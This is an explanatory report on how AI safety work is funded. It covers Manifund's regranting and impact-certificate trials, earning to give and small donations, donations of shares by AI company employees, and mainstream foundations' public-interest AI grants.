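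Richardson also discussed three grants that he considered poor fits for regranting, though not failures. For one of them, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave $250,000 of his budget to a new publication there. Richardson thought the publication was promising, but a donor who wanted to support Hendrycks' work could have given to the Center directly. Hendrycks objected that the publication was only a couple of weeks old. He thought Manifund should have judged him by an earlier $190,000 grant for a now widely used test of dangerous knowledge in AI models.

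Aschenbrenner gave $200,000 to Epoch AI for a confidential benchmark. Richardson worried that companies could use such a benchmark to train more capable models, and the secrecy made this risk hard for others to assess. Chen noticed that the poor fits were usually grants of $100,000 or more from one very busy regrantor to an established organisation.

Busy regrantors had already caused problems in 2023. The regrantors with the five largest budgets left much of their money unspent until the last weeks of the year, when several people made recommendations at once. The recommendations added up to more than the remaining budget, so Manifund turned down two grants it would otherwise have approved. The 11 regrantors with small budgets were more active, although they had less than a third as much money. They started 11 grants and contributed to 41, while the others started five and contributed to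 15.

Even when many people decide on grants, the money may still depend on a few donors. One anonymous donor paid for the large budgets in 2023, and most of the money for the small ones came from a Survival and Flourishing Fund grant to Manifund. Manifund had hoped good grants would persuade the public to add to the budgets, but individual donors mostly preferred to choose projects themselves.

### How an impact certificate works

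Regrantors still have to predict which projects will succeed. With impact certificates, investors make the prediction and the main funder waits for the results.

A certificate is a share of the credit for a project. Suppose that a researcher needs $10,000 to build a free tool for testing AI models. An investor pays her $10,000 for 40% of the credit, which values the whole project at $25,000, and she keeps 60%. A year later a foundation examines the tool, decides what it was worth and buys all the shares at that price:

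| Result | Foundation's price | Investor receives | Researcher receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can use the tool | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| A few people use it | $15,000 | $6,000 | $9,000 |
| It works as planned | $25,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| It becomes a standard test | $100,000 | $40,000 | $60,000 |

The investor makes a profit only if the foundation values the project at more than $25,000. If he expects it either to fail completely or to become a standard test, he breaks even on average when the chance of success is 25%:

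25% × $40,000 = $10,000

The chance of profit gives an investor a reason to look for projects that other people undervalue, and to help them after investing. On Manifund, investors must give any profits to charity, so a successful investor has more to donate.

The researcher also learns more than she would from an ordinary grant, which mostly shows her that someone liked the plan. If nobody will pay $10,000 for 40% of the credit, she learns before starting that people with money at stake doubt the project. When it ends, she learns what a knowledgeable buyer thinks of the result.

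### The trials from 2015 to 2024

In *$10k of Experimental EA Funding*, Christiano and Katja Grace, a researcher who studies the future of AI, offered to spend $10,000 in 2015 buying credit for good work, in ten rounds of $1,000. The first round had eight submissions, including research, translation and party planning. They bought half the credit for a blog post by Ben Kuhn on research into donation matching, at a price that valued the whole post at about $1,200. They warned that their evaluations were rough. Kuhn told readers in *Explaining impact purchases* that they should now consider the post only half as much of a good deed on his part.

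The buyers paid only for work that people had already done. As Christiano and Grace (2015), in *Projections vs. Evaluations*, recognised, this leaves open who will pay to start a project. Manifund's later trials brought in investors to solve that problem:

| Trial | Money | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten forecasting projects, 2023 | About $31,000 paid | 18 projects, with very uneven results |
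| Open Philanthropy essay contest, 2023 | No separate prize pool | Certificates for 5 essays, none of them winners |
| Manifold Community Fund, 2023–24 | $16,000 paid | 12 projects, the best of which had no early investors |
| ChinaTalk essay contest, 2024 | $6,000 in prizes | No interest from investors |
| Astral Codex Ten grants, 2024 | About $50,000 invested | 12 projects funded |

The first Astral Codex Ten trial was the most encouraging. Five judges valued the finished projects, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Impact Market Mini-Grants Results*. Some projects had failed and lost investors all their money, while others were worth far more than anyone had expected. One investor made 25 times the original stake. The market had worked as intended, but Manifund thought the projects were probably not quite as good as those from Alexander's earlier, ordinary grant round. But that round had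 offered much more money and covered more subjects, so the comparison is weak evidence about certificates themselves.

In the Manifold Community Fund, the buyer made offers every month instead of waiting until the end. The people running the projects turned down the early offers because they covered only the work done so far, and the projects would be worth more when finished. The best projects had attracted no investors at the start, so Manifund (2024) concluded that a simple prize would have worked just as well.

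The 2024 Astral Codex Ten market was the most ambitious. Alexander first gave $1.35 million directly to 33 projects, so investors could choose only among proposals he had not funded. Five funders, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, agreed to consider buying the results in 2025. About 140 eligible applicants expressed interest, but 44 had completed the paperwork when Astral Codex Ten announced the market.

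Investors were also scarce. Halfway through, Manifund recruited 24 people and gave each $500 from the donor Anton Makiievskyi to invest. They wrote thoughtful comments and helped allocate about $17,000, but some found the system extremely confusing and others disliked being asked to seek profits. They were also investing someone else's money, which weakens the market's main advantage. By the spring of 2024, Manifund had not found a case in which certificates led to better funding decisions.

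Commenters on Manifund's retrospective raised two further problems. Buyers may pay for work that people would have done anyway, and investors won't invest if they doubt that anyone will pay. A large, credible promise from a buyer would help only with the second problem.

### Who pays when a project does harm?

An investor in certificates can lose only what he paid, even if the project does far more damage. Suppose that the testing tool has a 50% chance of becoming a standard test worth $100,000, and a 50% chance of helping criminals to get round safeguards, causing $300,000 of damage. The expected results are:

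For society: ½ × $100,000 − ½ × $300,000 = −$100,000

For the investor: ½ × $40,000 − $10,000 = $10,000 profit

A careful grantmaker would refuse to fund the tool, but an investor who cares only about his return would buy the certificate. The researcher has the same bad incentive because she keeps 60% of the gains. Grantmakers are not penalized for the harm they cause either, but an ordinary grant does not reward them for taking the risk.

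The final buyer could refuse to pay more than the project had seemed worth at the start, taking the possible harm into account. The tool would then earn nothing even if it succeeded, and the investor would have no reason to fund it. This is probably the best fix, but the buyer has to work out what a sensible person would have predicted a year earlier, which is the kind of judgement certificates were meant to avoid. The buyers in the 2024 market promised to value finished projects as if they were proposals certain to succeed. Under that rule, a reckless project that happened to go well could earn as much as a safe one.

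Investors could also put down a deposit that they would lose if the project does harm. In the example, any deposit above $20,000 would turn the investor's expected profit into a loss. But small investors could not afford large deposits, and no deposit would cover a catastrophe. Some harms, such as the spread of a dangerous idea, might also be impossible to trace to one project.

Letting people bet against a project would give critics a reason to speak up. The Manifold Community Fund's trading system had no such option, and Manifund thought this might explain why all the prices were too high. But these bets cannot push a price below zero, so they do not make anyone pay for damage a project does.

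The simplest protection is to keep dangerous projects off the market. Manifund's trials mostly involved forecasting tools, essays and community projects, which carried little risk. A market for research on AI or biology would need much stricter screening, and the screeners would hold some of the power that the market was supposed to spread.

### Prizes and shared reviewing

A retroactive prize rewards finished work without investors or shares. The Corrigibility Research Fund, which Max Harms manages at Lightcone Infrastructure, uses prizes for research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. It paid $27,000 for existing work in July 2026 and announced another $48,000 in September. The fund also makes ordinary grants, because prizes come too late for someone who cannot afford to start. It gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants in its first round.

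The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a much larger prize, of $5 million to $20 million, for starting mutual inspections among leading AI companies. Under independent supervision, the companies would help check each other for security risks before deploying new models. Tallinn has promised at least $5 million. Because the fund is paying for a specific result, it has less to judge afterwards than a buyer in a general market for good deeds.

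The 2026 grantmaking.ai round instead divided the reviewing among several people. Makiievskyi provided the $1 million, and three Manifund regrantors, Ryan Kidd, Leech and Marcus Abramovitch, were the first reviewers, according to *Find funding fast*. Applicants could import an existing Manifund proposal. The money covered 33 of the 581 applications. Funding the other 58 that reviewers had endorsed would have cost roughly $1.8 million more at the same average grant size, but by November the platform had not announced a second round.

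### What has lasted

Regranting has lasted best. Abramovitch now also runs a $500,000 programme on Manifund, the Falcon Fund, which aims to decide within a week. Since 2026, donors with at least $50,000 have been able to join as regrantors with their own money. *Who we'd like as regrantors* names Hoogland, Schneider and other successful grantees as people Manifund would like to recruit. Public proposals have also continued. They are easy to understand, and a donor can support one without learning how a market works.

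Impact certificates have not found regular users. Manifund still considers impact markets the best way known to coordinate philanthropy on a large scale, but says its small trials "didn't pan out" because the extra complexity was not worth it. Nobody signed up for a session it proposed on the subject at a 2026 conference where Christiano and Alexander were speaking.

Manifund now suggests that more founders start ordinary companies, since investors and courts already understand shares. The Tactical Opportunities Fund has invested $400,000 in the company Equistamp through Manifund. Manifund's *Why self-fund your regranting* says any proceeds from these investments normally return to the regrantor's account to be used again. Shareholders can also lose only what they invested, so using ordinary companies does not remove the incentive to gamble. It also does little for nonprofits such as METR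 and MATS, which do much of the field's work and have no shares to sell.

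## Individual donors, earning to give and small donations

Earning to give means taking a better-paid job than one otherwise would and donating much of the extra income to nonprofits. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, popularized the idea. According to 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give*, people who do this typically donate 20% to 50% of their salary and should choose a job that is harmless or useful in itself.

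### How the advice changed

In 2014, the philosopher William MacAskill argued for earning to give by asking whether someone in a lucrative career could pay for at least one charity worker as capable as themselves. This is often possible because salaries vary so much between careers, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Earning to give*. Someone who takes a charity job also usually displaces another applicant who would have done it nearly as well. And a donor can switch to a better charity at any time without changing jobs.

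Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer at Google, became the standard example of earning to give. On a salary of $250,000, he could give away $125,000, almost enough to pay two nonprofit chief executives $65,000 each.

MacAskill's argument works best if charities are short of money and can easily fill their jobs. Brian Tomasik, another early advocate, acknowledged in Reducing Suffering's *Why activists should consider making lots of money* that direct work may matter much more when nobody else would do it. By 2015, 80,000 Hours thought only a small proportion of altruistic graduates should earn to give in the long term. The main reason was that the most promising causes were shorter of skilled people than of money, according to Effective Altruism Concepts' *Earning to give*.

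This applies even more to AI safety today. If Coefficient Giving spends $1 billion in 2026, it will spend the equivalent of Kaufman's $125,000 in a little over an hour. Coefficient Giving's *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* attributes the many gaps in the field mainly to a lack of promising applications. If a capable founder stays at a bank to earn money to donate, their project may never exist. Kaufman left Google in 2022 to work on detecting future pandemics, and now gives much less.

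80,000 Hours no longer considers earning to give the best choice for most people, but still recommends it to those who are well suited to a high-paying job and have no equally good way to help directly. It suggests asking an organisation whether it would rather have, say, $30,000 a year or another member of staff. The answer can change with the amount of funding available. After FTX collapsed in 2022, for example, the Long-Term Future Fund was turning away projects it would have liked to support.

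The fraud committed by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, damaged the reputation of earning to give. He had said he was earning to give, and 80,000 Hours had promoted him as an example before the fraud came to light. 80,000 Hours now advises against harmful careers even if the donations seem to outweigh the harm. This makes a well-paid job at an AI company a difficult case for someone worried about AI, because the work may bring the danger closer while the donations are meant to reduce it.

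### How much small donors give

Few organisations publish figures for small donors, but Longview Philanthropy reports that its public Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, an average of about $690 each. The fund made six grants that year, for work such as discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control, and research on how AI could help people misuse biology. The small donors' contribution was modest compared with the more than $60 million Longview directed in total that year.

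The new Transformative AI Fund also accepts gifts of any size. EA Funds argues that most individuals will do more good through such a fund than by choosing projects themselves, because people who donate on their own tend to find organisations with good publicity, which often need the money least. They also have to repeat vetting work that a fund can spread over many grants. EA Funds makes an exception for donors who know the field and its people well.

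Safety organisations also appeal directly to the public. FAR AI's donation page, *Invest in a future where AI benefits everyone*, requests money for its own research, its support for other researchers, and international policy events. MIRI had a stronger reason to look for donors after the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round, because most of the funding recommended for MIRI depended on what other people gave.

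### When a small gift matters

A small donor can support work that the largest funder has turned down. PauseAI US, for example, campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Its director, Holly Elmore, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund it in order to serve Anthropic's interests, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* In *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, an individual donor argues that a pause also seems the best answer to problems such as AI's effects on animals, though the donor holds this view only weakly.

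The effect of a donation is easier to judge when Coefficient has already turned the group down, because a $5,000 gift will not replace a Coefficient grant. But the donor should find out why Coefficient said no, since the reason may be that the work is poor.

Many small gifts can also show that a campaign has public support. A campaign that raises $50,000 from 1,000 people can tell a senator that 1,000 people cared enough to donate. A $50,000 grant from a billionaire's foundation would pay for the same amount of staff time but wouldn't give the senator that reason to listen.

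For the 2026 elections, an individual could legally give a candidate for Congress at most $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. Raising $700,000 from individuals therefore required at least 100 donors, however rich they were. Billionaires could still give unlimited amounts to independent groups that supported the candidate.

By March 2026, Anthropic employees had given $401,250 to campaigns supporting four politicians, including Alex Bores in New York and Scott Wiener in California. Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that promotes AI safeguards, but Anthropic (2026) says the group cannot use this money to influence elections. The employees' gifts totaled about 1% of that amount, but the campaigns could use them to help elect candidates.

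A small gift can also bring in a larger one through a matching pledge. Coefficient has occasionally offered to match other donors' gifts dollar for dollar. Some grantees limit the share of their income that comes from Good Ventures, and a gift to one of them can have the same effect, but only if the group has reached its limit and Good Ventures wants to give more.

### Coefficient's claim of two to five times

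In October 2025, Coefficient Giving said it could typically recommend grants to outside donors that were two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grant. It gave four reasons:

- Good Ventures declines some outstanding grants.
- Policy groups benefit from donors who fit their politics or country.
- Other funders may see opportunities that Coefficient misses.
- AI safety as a whole gets too little money. Philanthropists spend about 20 times as much on reducing climate change, by Coefficient's estimate.

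Matching alone could account for much of the advantage. Suppose that Good Ventures' marginal grant does one unit of good per dollar and a better project does 1.5. An outside donor gives the project $1, which lets it accept another $1 from Good Ventures. Good Ventures then has $1 less for its marginal grant, so the net gain is:

2 × 1.5 − 1 = 2

The donor has done twice as much good as Good Ventures' marginal dollar, although the project is only one and a half times as good as the marginal grant. For the donor to do five times as much good this way, the project would have to be three times as good as the marginal grant. That is still quite believable, since Berger considers many of Coefficient's best grants far better than its marginal ones.

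Still, there are reasons to be cautious about the range besides the lack of a published calculation. Coefficient's fourth reason does not support the comparison, because a general shortage of money makes Good Ventures' dollars more valuable too. The estimate also depends on the judgement of the staff whose blind spots outside donors might correct.

The figure may also be out of date. Coefficient's AI giving was on course to almost triple between 2025 and 2026. A larger budget usually means weaker marginal grants, which would raise the multiple. But other funders have also grown, and may already have paid for the best projects that Good Ventures did not fund.

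Small donors have the least reason to rely on the claim. Coefficient Giving offers tailored recommendations to people who give at least $250,000 a year. Someone giving $1,000 has to find these opportunities alone or trust a fund to find them.

### Donor lotteries

Choosing a good project can take as long for a $1,000 gift as for a $100,000 grant. A donor lottery lets a group of people leave the research to whoever wins. Suppose that 100 people each put in $1,000. A random draw picks one of them, who decides which charities receive the whole $100,000. Each person has a 1% chance of winning, so the average amount each can expect to direct is:

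1% × $100,000 = $1,000

On average, each donor in the lottery gets to direct the same amount they put in. The lottery does not change the total that charities receive, but it saves research time. If all 100 donors had each spent 20 hours on research, they would have used 2,000 hours. The winner can spend 100 hours instead, which saves the group 1,900 hours and still gives the decision five times as much attention as any one donor would have given it.

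Entrants in a donor lottery do not need to trust each other's judgement. A careless person who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 1% chance of directing the whole pot, but without the lottery would certainly have spent the $1,000 carelessly. The other entrants' chances remain proportional to their own contributions.

The AI safety *Donation guide* suggests a lottery as one option for people with up to 50 hours to spend on their giving, alongside funds and trusted acquaintances. A lottery is a poor fit for some of the purposes above. A charity that wants to show broad support gets one donor instead of 100, and the winner cannot give $100,000 to a candidate for Congress. The winner also decides where the other 99 entrants' money goes, which many people would find less satisfying than making a small gift of their own.

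### Employees of AI companies

The newest individual donors own shares in the companies that safety organisations worry about. In November 2025, OpenAI let current and former staff donate their shares after a wait of about 18 months, according to Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025). They had only a short time to decide how much to give.

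Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, had already sold some of his shares. In *My 2025 donations so far* (2025) he lists about $460,000 in gifts, of which $360,000 was his own money and $100,000 came from his Manifund regranting budget. The largest were $100,000 each to Lightcone, Apart Research (which runs AI safety hackathons) and a researcher called Sahil. The Survival and Flourishing Fund matched the gift to Lightcone, but Ngo did not know about the match when he gave.

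Ngo soon decided that he should have given Apart perhaps half as much and should not have spent about $25,000 on a public debate in London. He had tried to fund what the safety community as a whole should support, but now prefers to back people whose research he understands unusually well. He also plans to spend much of his budget on research assistants for himself. This could produce original work, but without the outside check that a separate grantmaker provides.

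He does not encourage people to donate unless they have a few million dollars, because he wants influential people to make decisions without feeling short of money. A commenter objected that this excludes almost everyone, including people who feel secure with far less. The threshold would exclude most people who earn to give.

Anthropic encourages its staff to donate shares by adding shares of its own. Under the programme, the company gives three shares for each one donated by an early employee, and one for each share donated by an employee whose offer letter is dated 17 May 2024 or later. At $83 a share, the price in Anthropic's stock market launch in November 2026, an early employee who donated 1,000 shares would give $83,000 and the charity would receive $332,000. About half of the staff take part, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*.

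The table combines figures from KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* and UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which reports estimates by TechCrunch.

| Source | Value | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Seven co-founders | $112B | Promise to give away 80% of their shares |
| Employees | About $23B | Estimated pledges |
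| Company match | About $53B | Estimated value of shares reserved for earlier pledges |
| Match for gifts made in August 2026 | About $2B | Shares transferred in October |

The $2 billion is the most certain of these amounts. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that the founders' promise is voluntary and can be revoked. Its value also depends on the share price. In March, Transformer valued the promise at $37.8 billion. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some will put them in donor-advised funds, where the money can stay for years before it reaches an operating charity.

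Not all of this is for AI safety, since employees can choose global health, animal welfare or other causes. Shares pledged to charities also cannot go to political candidates later, which may be a drawback for donors who think the next few elections will decide how governments regulate AI.

Kat Rosqueta, who runs a centre on philanthropy at the University of Pennsylvania, worries that people who have worked hard in one part of the technology industry know little about the problems they will fund. Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, would be very enthusiastic if they used the money to improve their own industry, which they know better than anyone. That knowledge is a good reason to let them judge technical research, but a weaker reason to let them decide how strictly governments should regulate their employer.

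Donations from Anthropic employees may make it harder for nonprofits to stay independent of the company. Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy, has pointed out that Anthropic employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits that might do these reviews. A nonprofit that sells donated shares at once no longer profits if the price rises, but it may still hope for another gift next year. Groups that strongly criticise the company may receive less. According to Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to receive much.

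Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, while METR, which tests their models, refuses money from the companies, their executives and people METR works with directly on major risk decisions. METR told Transformer that it is usually stricter in practice. But it did not mention investors when it described this rule, and in 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $548,000 for METR from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's first large funding round. Donors with no stake in an AI company may be valuable to a group like METR even if their gifts are small.

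## Mainstream foundations and the public-interest case for AI governance

Some of the foundations that now fund work on AI were rich long before there were AI companies to invest in. The Ford Foundation is 90 years old and has a $16 billion endowment, according to its *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. MacArthur, Hewlett, Mozilla and the Omidyar Network, which eBay founder Pierre Omidyar set up with his wife, also fund work on AI. These foundations usually speak of AI in the public interest rather than AI safety, and much of their money goes to civil-society groups such as digital rights campaigners, journalists and consumer organisations.

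### The case for starting with people already affected

AI already affects people who never chose to use it. Lenders use software to decide whom to turn down. The European AI & Society Fund's *Our impact in 2024* mentions gig workers who lost their jobs because of an algorithm's decision, and chatbots that produced election misinformation. The fund, which pools money from European and American foundations, supports groups trying to protect children from chatbots that encourage self-harm.

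The foundations think these people should help write the rules. "The stakes are too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies," said John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, in October 2025.

The reasons for this are practical as well as democratic. A warehouse worker may know that monitoring software counts toilet breaks as idleness, which an engineer checking the software's overall accuracy could easily miss. Funders can also find out fairly soon whether the work succeeds, for example when a court decides whether a government must disclose how its software works. By contrast, nobody can observe a catastrophe that a grant prevented.

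The public seems receptive. In a Pew survey that Ford cites, 55% of American adults wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives.

### From $27 million to a promised $500 million

In January 2017 the Knight Foundation, the Omidyar Network, LinkedIn founder Reid Hoffman and others started a $27 million fund to bring the humanities and social sciences into AI development, according to Omidyar Network's *MIT Media Lab and Harvard’s Berkman Klein Center to be anchor institutions* (2017). Hewlett also donated to the fund, which became the Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative. The initiative concentrated on what its website called "near-term arenas", starting with criminal justice, the media and self-driving cars.

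Harvard and MIT received $5.9 million of the first $7.6 million, according to MIT Media Lab's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund commits $7.6M*. Seven other groups shared the rest. AI Now, a research institute in New York, studied bias and the use of AI in healthcare. Access Now helped European data protection authorities write guidelines on people's right to an explanation. The initiative had awarded about $23 million to 39 grantees by the time it ended in 2022, according to an evaluation on the Knight Foundation's website (2022).

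The next effort came in November 2023, when ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar, joined US Vice President Kamala Harris in announcing a pledge of more than $200 million. Omidyar Network's *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023) lists five aims: protecting democracy and rights, using AI for public benefit, strengthening workers, making AI companies accountable and developing international rules.

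Much of this money may not have been new. The Mozilla Foundation (2023) described it as $200 million to invest, but the MacArthur Foundation said the members were "already investing" more than that. The pledge is therefore better understood as a promise to coordinate than as an extra $200 million.

Six of the ten foundations then joined Humanity AI, a coalition that in October 2025 promised $500 million over five years. Its other founding members are Doris Duke, Lumina, Mellon and Siegel. Spread evenly, the $500 million would come to $100 million a year, about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI in 2026. Members make some grants from their own budgets and others from a shared fund, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Big Philanthropy teams up to take on Big AI*.

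| Effort | Money announced | Grants with a published total |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics and Governance of AI Initiative, 2017–2022 | $27M | About $23M |
| Ten-foundation pledge, 2023 | Over $200M, some of it already in use | None in the announcements |
| Humanity AI, 2025–2030 | $500M | $8M from the common fund and $10M from MacArthur |
| European AI & Society Fund, since 2020 | €10M raised in a recent 18-month period | €13.6M |

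Humanity AI announced the $8 million in May 2026. Ten organisations received $500,000 each, and a programme of public discussions about AI received $3 million. The coalition reserved another $10 million for an open call. The MacArthur Foundation says its own $10 million includes $2 million each for AI Now, the Brookings Institution and the London School of Economics.

One year into the five-year commitment, the $18 million in named grants is less than 4% of the promised $500 million. Actual giving is probably higher, because the coalition's announcements do not break down what Ford, Mozilla, Omidyar and the other members gave separately. This also makes it hard to tell whether a member has increased its AI budget or relabeled grants it would have made anyway.

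Hewlett belongs to neither of the later coalitions but supports the European AI & Society Fund. The fund has worked with 20 funders and awarded €13.6 million in 27 countries since 2020, according to its own *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. Coefficient's single grant to Resolution in 2026 was about ten times that amount.

### Programme officers, renewals and an open call

At a traditional foundation, a programme officer manages grants in one field, such as labour or higher education. The officer gets to know the field's organisations, invites some of them to submit proposals and recommends grants to senior staff or the board. This approach suits groups that need years to build expertise, but it favours those the officer already knows. AI Now and Data & Society, two New York research institutes, were both grantees in 2017, and both have now received money from MacArthur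 and from Humanity AI's common fund.

The European AI & Society Fund prefers long, flexible support because civil-society groups have to follow a law from the first draft to its enforcement. In a recent round, it considered 24 existing grantees and renewed funding for 14 of them for two years, according to its *€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations redirecting AI*. The grants averaged about €64,000 a year, roughly one salary, and eight of the groups could receive theirs as unrestricted funding. According to its *5 lessons from our grantmaking and field building to take into 2026*, the fund also offers grantees €5,000 for training or wellbeing, which 29 of them requested in 2025.

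Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (September 2026) gives communities a larger role by requiring applicants to show that the people most affected set the goals and drive the work. For example, a union might negotiate limits on AI surveillance at work, or teachers might hold an assembly to write guidelines for schools. Grants range from $75,000 to $1 million and can last three years. The coalition will not fund projects that only do research or mainly teach people to use AI tools.

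The $10 million would pay for ten of the largest grants or about 130 of the smallest. Applications closed on 21 October.

### A chatbot, a court case and public libraries

Algorithm Audit, a small Dutch nonprofit, received €179,400 over two years from the European fund to develop tests for chatbots that governments use to answer citizens' questions. Many of these chatbots search official documents before replying, so the group will check whether they find the right information as well as whether they treat people fairly. An independent commission will consider what these chatbots should be allowed to tell people. An earlier grant let Algorithm Audit hire full-time staff and lead work on a Dutch technical standard.

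Civio, a Spanish organisation of investigative journalists, received a renewal grant of €77,000. Before the renewal, it had gone to court because the government would not release the code of BOSCO, the software that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity bills. Civio won in Spain's Supreme Court, an unusually clear result for a group of this size. It will now use the precedent against other authorities that cite intellectual property or security to keep their algorithms secret, and campaign for a national register of such systems.

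Humanity AI gave $3 million of its first $8 million to AI Civics, which Data & Society leads. In its first phase, AI Civics will work with the Digital Public Library of America to bring people together in public libraries across the United States to discuss how communities can influence AI. Libraries can reach people who would never attend a policy conference. But these discussions will change little unless a school board, employer or legislator acts on them, and the announcement does not explain how that would happen. Given the size of the grant, it would be worth defining success in advance.

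### Where the two agendas meet

Audits are the most obvious interest the two kinds of funder share. Outsiders need access to test a welfare chatbot or to check whether a model could help build a weapon, and the owner may refuse it. Interpretability has also attracted both kinds of funder. The 2017 initiative paid the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge to study the legal and technical sides of interpretability, nine years before Schmidt Sciences' call on the subject.

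The European fund gave €200,000 to Enforce, a unit of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties that wants AI regulators and human rights authorities to share information when they apply the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) lobbied for the same law's duties for general-purpose models. Enforce's work overlaps only partly with FLI's, because the EU's AI Office enforces those duties, not the national authorities.

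Both sides also care about liability. CDT Europe received €120,000, partly to follow up on its research into how people harmed by AI can obtain a remedy. Jaan Tallinn wants developers to pay for harm. A broad liability law could cover both a wrongly refused loan and an AI-assisted cyberattack. It would do less about the extreme cases that worry Tallinn most, since no company could pay for a global catastrophe.

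Whistleblower protection laws could help both a content moderator who reports dangerous working conditions and an engineer who reports a concealed safety test. Part of the fund's €160,000 grant to Foxglove, a legal group, supports moderators and more than 900 Amazon workers in disputes with technology companies. The grant also covers data centres, competition and governments' use of AI, and is not specifically for whistleblowing.

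Concern about concentrated power has brought people from the two camps together. Anthony Aguirre of FLI and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty are among the co-founders of the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 member organisations and aims to loosen a few corporations' control over AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom and Fairness Tracks also cover parts of this problem. Some research centres have taken money from both kinds of donor, including Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which has received grants from Open Philanthropy and Hewlett.

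Yet concern about concentrated power can also divide the two sides. Humanity AI gives priority to projects that use open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, because communities can control them without depending on a company. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk consider this openness dangerous in the most capable models, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer cannot recall the copies. A school that adapts an existing open model adds almost nothing to that danger, but a campaign to release every frontier model's weights could add much more.

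### Do mainstream foundations neglect extreme risks?

None of the grants that Humanity AI and MacArthur have described is explicitly about loss of control over AI or AI-designed biological weapons. Humanity AI lists security as a priority, but the examples in its launch announcement are driverless cars and credit decisions. Its open call covers only education, work and culture, leaving out security and democracy (Humanity AI, 2026). Someone who expects AI to escape human control within a few years would find these choices hard to defend, because fair lending rules would not help borrowers if that happened.

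The Gates Foundation is an even clearer case. In September 2026 it pledged $1 billion over two years to widen access to AI, with 40% for education, 40% for health and the rest for farming and digital projects such as language data. Bill Gates had just called for slower AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gates Foundation commits $1 billion to improving global AI access* (2026). He also accepts that AI will help people commit cyberattacks and bioterrorism. But his foundation focuses more on spreading AI's benefits than on funding safeguards, as the Associated Press' *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1B* reports. Moving 5% of the pledge to safety would provide $50 million, more than Tallinn is giving through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round.

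The foundations' best reply is that they should do what they are good at. An officer who has spent ten years on labour law can recognise a good union project but would struggle to judge a proposal on alignment. Coefficient and others already employ people who can judge one. Work on present-day harms may also prepare governments for worse dangers. A regulator that has learned to inspect a credit algorithm has at least some of the staff, legal powers and experience it would need to inspect a more dangerous system. At least some of the foundations also consider extreme dangers. When the ten announced their pledge in 2023, Michele Lawrence Jawando of the Omidyar Network wanted to steer AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

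This is a good reason for Ford not to start an alignment programme, but a weaker reason to stay out of policy on the most capable models. Advocates in that area need donors other than Coefficient, and a foundation with Ford's reputation could reach politicians who distrust technology billionaires.

### Do extreme-risk funders distract from present harm?

The opposite complaint became prominent after FLI's open letter of March 2023. Timnit Gebru, who founded the DAIR Institute, and her co-authors on a well-known critique of language models replied that the letter focused on hypothetical risks and ignored existing harms from AI, such as the exploitation of workers. Humanity AI now funds DAIR. Such critics also suspect that talk of superhuman machines helps AI companies by making their products sound powerful and directing regulators towards future models instead of the ones on sale.

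*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested part of this claim in survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential threats made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which remained their greater concern. This is good evidence about public opinion but weaker evidence about legislators, who have time for only a few AI bills a year. Still, one law can serve both aims. The EU's AI Act restricts social scoring, which the European fund's grantees had campaigned against, and also regulates the most capable models.

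Donors who fund work on extreme AI risks have not obviously taken money from other causes. Jaan Tallinn would be unlikely to give his fortune to labour rights groups if he stopped worrying about extinction. The critics are right that far more philanthropic money goes to extreme risks than to groups like Civio, but mainstream foundations could change that. US private foundations generally have to spend about 5% of their assets each year, which is roughly $800 million for the Ford Foundation.

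## What the funders disagree about: which work reduces risk, and when to spend

Funders who worry about the same catastrophe can still disagree about how to reduce the risk. The table gives each funder's main claim, the grants that follow from it, and a result that would count against it.

| Funder | How risk falls | Typical grants | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Slower development leaves time to make AI safe | Policy groups, controls built into chips | Rules pass, but AI advances just as fast elsewhere |
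| Future of Life Institute | Only governments can bind every developer | Campaigns, policy work, media | Years of campaigning leave the laws no stricter |
| Schmidt Sciences | Better science predicts when AI will fail | University research | Findings do not hold for newer models |
| Founders Pledge | Rival powers learn to cooperate on AI | Unofficial talks, tests of models | Talks continue without affecting any government's decisions |
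| Astralis Foundation | Local groups persuade governments in Asia and Europe | Policy and research centres there | Those governments cannot influence the leading developers |
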